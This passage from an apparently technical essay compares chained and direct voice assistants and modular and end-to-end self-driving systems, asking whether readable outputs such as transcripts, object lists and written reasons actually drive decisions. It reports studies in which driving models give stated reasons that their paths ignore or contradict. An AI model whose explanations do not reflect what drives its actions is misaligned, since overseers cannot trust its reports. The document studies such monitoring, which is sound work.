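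OpenAI sells both designs, so it has less reason than most companies to favour one. Its developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends a chain "when each stage needs to be visible or replaceable". A developer can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, and generate speech only after the system has an approved answer. The guide recommends a single model that works directly with audio when developers need low delay, interruptions and natural turn-taking. OpenAI also offers GPT-Live, in which one model listens and talks while a separate backend reasons and calls tools. Developers who run their own backend can log the requests it receives.

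Measurements from 2026 don't consistently favour either design. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) tested how well systems find the evidence needed to answer a spoken question. *AzeroS* (2026) used VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, and *VAmoS Bench* (2026) had voice agents complete tasks over the phone.

| Task | Chain | Direct model |
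|---|---|---|
| Drone commands | 79%, 202 ms | 93%, 7 ms |
| Finding evidence for an answer | 90.9%, 529 ms | 91.2%, 238 ms |
| VoiceBench | 76.1 | 72.9 |
| Phone calls | 69–71% | 64% |

The direct models were much faster in both studies with comparable timings. They were also more accurate on these two narrow tasks, although the difference on finding evidence was tiny. The chains did better on the broader tests of assistants. On VoiceBench, a text-only model scored 77.5, so transcription lowered the chain's score by only about 1.5 points. The difference on phone calls is less certain, because the standard errors were as high as 5.5 points and the systems used different language models.

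The drone experiment also suggests running both designs and comparing their answers. The chain and the best direct network never failed on the same command, so comparing them would have caught every error in that test, though a developer would have had to check roughly 28% of the commands. The direct network learned partly by imitating a text model, and without that training its accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

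Billa made a fairer comparison by pairing Whisper with the same language model that each open direct model contains. One of the direct models, Ultravox, behaved very much like its matching chain. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a text was positive or negative. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

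In 81% of those shared errors, the transcription was correct. A developer could have read the transcript and found nothing wrong, because the mistake happened inside the language model. This counts against expecting a readable interface to reveal most faults. Transcripts would have helped more with judgements of sentiment, where 66% of shared errors involved a faulty transcription and losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

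Background noise hurt the chain less than the direct models. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, a chain using the larger version of Whisper lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a direct model from Google, beat the chain by 2.0 points on sentiment in clean recordings but trailed it by 5.6 points in noise.

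Billa found little sign that open direct models have an advantage when tone matters, which is where their advantage should be greatest. In a seven-emotion test using dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the same chain scored 51.8% and three open direct models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Gemini scored 51.9%, but it was better than the chain at detecting sarcasm, scoring 68.1% to the chain's 60.0%. *AzeroS*, however, reports that direct models did much better than chains on AIR-Bench, which includes questions about emotion and tone. The choice of test and the model's training evidently matter, and newer direct models may use tone better than those Billa tested.

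Billa also looked for a hidden transcript inside the direct models by using each model's output layer to turn activations from earlier in its computation into words. By the last layer tested in Ultravox, 34% of the resulting tokens appeared in the real transcript. When Billa gave these words to a separate copy of the language model, its choices of news category closely matched Ultravox's (a kappa of 0.94), but its judgements of sentiment hardly did (0.14). An observer can therefore recover enough from Ultravox to tell what a recording is about, but not enough to replace a transcript.

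To check whether the models needed this hidden text, Billa erased the directions in their activations that predicted words. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all five tasks. Erasing the same number of random directions reduced Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. This supports Billa's conclusion that the models depend on text, but the erasure may have removed more than the transcript. Guessing among four news categories would give 25%, so a score near zero suggests that the models had stopped producing valid answers.

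Erasing pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotions and 4.0 on sarcasm. A probe could partly recover pitch and loudness from the model's last layers, so information about the speaker's voice had reached the language model, which made little use of it. Replacing a transcript with a direct connection therefore removes a readable stage without necessarily improving how well the system recognizes tone.

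Some developers keep part of the chain. In one version of *FireRedChat* (2025), a single model listens to the user and writes a reply, and a separate program speaks it. The speech program also receives the user's recording so that it can speak in a suitable tone. Developers can still read the reply, but the model writes it directly from the audio, without a separate transcript. They would also need to log the recording to explain why the assistant sounded cheerful or concerned.

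### Separate stages in driving

A traditional self-driving system has a perception stage that detects objects, a prediction stage that forecasts their movements and a planning stage that chooses a path. Programmers decide what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). If a pedestrian is looking at a phone and the record has no field for this, the planner can't take it into account. In an end-to-end network, training on the final path determines what information the planner receives, usually as activations.

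UniAD, an influential research system from 2023, kept separate stages but put them in one network. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its stages pass learned vectors to each other, and its developers trained them with the final plan in mind. Engineers can display the objects, maps and forecasts that the stages produce, but *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that these stages took 71.8% of UniAD's running time. A network that replaced them with simpler components ran in 138 milliseconds instead of 465.

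The planner may not need every intermediate output that engineers can inspect. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites research on the PARA-Drive driving system, which found that planning is more sensitive to some earlier outputs than to others and that the stages don't always have to run one after another. *MAP* (2025) describes switching off the outputs of several modules in an existing driving network, which made planning only marginally worse. One suggested reason is that the planner had never used those outputs effectively. If so, they explained little about why it chose a path, even if they were accurate.

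Another possible reason is that the test was too easy. In open-loop tests, researchers compare a planned path with the one a human driver took, but the car never follows the plan. A planner can often do well by continuing the car's current motion. In closed-loop tests, the simulated car follows its own plan, so small mistakes can lead it into situations the human driver never faced. *VERDI* (2025) found that closed-loop driving was best when training guided the perception, prediction and planning stages together. To improve collision avoidance, *MAP* also proposes restoring some of the modules it left out.

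These results favor training the intermediate stages together, but they don't show that networks drive better without those stages. *UniTeD* (2026) found that joint perception and planning outperformed performing them separately, and attributes the gain to more information passing between the two and less accumulation of errors. The drawback, as with other modules trained together, is that the vectors passed between stages can acquire meanings that no display shows.

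### What the companies say

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about how modular their systems should be, and their public arguments tend to favour their own products. Mobileye, which sells driving systems made of specialised components, argues in *Compound AI* (2025) for separate models for sensing, planning and acting. Its *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* warns that end-to-end decisions can be difficult to interpret, validate or modify. Wayve sells the opposite approach. *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, presents the view of Wayve's chief executive that one large network would outperform hand-coded modules.

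Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, presents General Motors' case for combining modular and end-to-end systems. Agarwal rates modular systems as easy to inspect and validate but poor at handling unfamiliar situations, and end-to-end systems as the reverse. This is plausible, but Agarwal provides no measurements. A Waymo vice president says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

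Tesla's head of AI said that the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug". This may be the most credible statement on the subject, because he was acknowledging an advantage of a design Tesla has abandoned. According to Understanding AI, he said the company changed course because it found human values very hard to write down as rules.

The designs differ less than the arguments about them suggest. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end and passes learned vectors between its components, but also outputs readable objects and road features. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram of its system includes a separate "safety expert" component. An observer can therefore compare these cars by asking which readable outputs each system produces and which decisions depend on them.

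### When a display does not drive the decision

A common compromise is to train one network both to drive and to display what it detects. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a typical training objective as

L = L_perception + βL_planning

where the first term penalises mistakes in perception, the second penalises mistakes in planning, and β sets the balance between them. The added term can make training easier, and it gives engineers something they can check. But in the simplest version, the network converts its sensor data x into activations h = f(x), then computes the display as D(h) and the path as P(h). Nothing passes from the display to the planner. The screen can show a cyclist in exactly the right place while the planner ignores everything in h that represents the cyclist.

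Agarwal's design gives the planner both the detected objects and the activations. The displayed objects can therefore influence the decision, but the planner can still rely on the activations alone. To check for this, an engineer can delete a cyclist from only the object list, and then from the camera images. If only the second change affects the path, the planner is getting its information about the cyclist from somewhere other than the list.

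Some newer driving systems display written reasons instead of objects. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and typically write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before producing a path. NVIDIA says the explanations from its Alpamayo models improve safety auditing. Several groups have tested whether such explanations affect the path.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models and replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model with no camera images scored 92.92, while one that had images but no information about the car's speed, past movement or route scored 54.56. The models had apparently learned to extend the car's recent movement. When the researchers reversed the sideways part of that movement, one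 model still gave correct reasons for turning one way but planned a path the other way in every sample they inspected.

Models that hardly use their cameras are a weak test of whether better ones use their reasons. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore tested four existing models. They had each model write its reasons, edited the text, and let the model produce a path from the edited version. Since any change of wording might shift the path, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

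effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

where each shift is the average distance in metres from the model's original path. The table also gives the shift when they blanked the cameras, for scale. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two sets of scenes.

| Model | Reasons deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
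| AutoVLA, second set | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Changing ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing its text. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning, but that effect was only 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

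A driving model isn't necessarily defective if editing its stated reasons has little effect on how the car drives. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "accelerate" while the cameras still show the pedestrian, the car should stop. But if the car can act against the stated reasons, its driving must depend partly on something else, so the text doesn't fully explain it.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the path. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 (46%), about the rate expected by chance. Alpamayo-1.5 was therefore one of the worst models at matching its text to its path, although its path responded most to edited reasons. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path even though editing the decision had a limited effect. The two may agree because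 both depend on the same scene and driving instructions. An observer could use AutoVLA's text to predict which way the car will go, but should be cautious about using it to explain why.

The measurement may partly explain the result for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers judged direction by where the path ended, but the model's descriptions often involve small manoeuvres, such as nudging left around a stopped truck. A car that does this and then returns to its lane could end up on either side. Measuring the path where it passes the truck would be a better test.

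Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the object, which shows that they respond to the scene. But the path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

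Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared 13 models' answers to questions about cause and effect on the road with the accuracy of their paths. The correlation between the share of correct answers and the error in the path was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and saw no change in its path, but only in one scene. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues is better evidence that the model's reasons have some influence on its path.

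### Making readable outputs matter

Developers can train models to give more consistent reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the path even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic to check whether a model's description matched the scene, whether its reasons followed from the description, and whether its decision and path followed from its reasons. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading model.

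That is a useful gain in driving, but Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. The critic checks only whether the text and the path agree. A developer who trains a model this way still needs to edit its stated reasons and see whether the path changes, and may need to do so more carefully because training has made the text more convincing.

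Another approach is to make the decision depend on named concepts, as in a concept bottleneck. Motional, a robotaxi company, says its CW-Net works this way, so if the car brakes, a named concept caused it to. MIT, whose researchers helped develop CW-Net, reports that it helped a safety driver on a private track predict how a real car would behave in surprising situations. That is stronger evidence that the explanations are useful than their plausibility alone. However, the researchers also designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners. Its concepts can fully explain decisions CW-Net makes itself, but if the original planner is driving, they explain only the imitation.

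Readable outputs can also matter without determining the path, if a separate safety check uses them. Waymo says that its readable objects and road features support safety checks while the car is driving, and that a separate layer verifies each path the model proposes. Agarwal describes similar guardrails based on physics, drivable space and safety margins. If such a check rejects any path that passes too close to a listed object, an engineer may learn little from the list about why the planner proposed a path, but it helps explain why the check allowed it. After a collision, the engineer can see whether the object was on the list. If it was missing, perception failed; otherwise, they should examine the recorded position and the rule.
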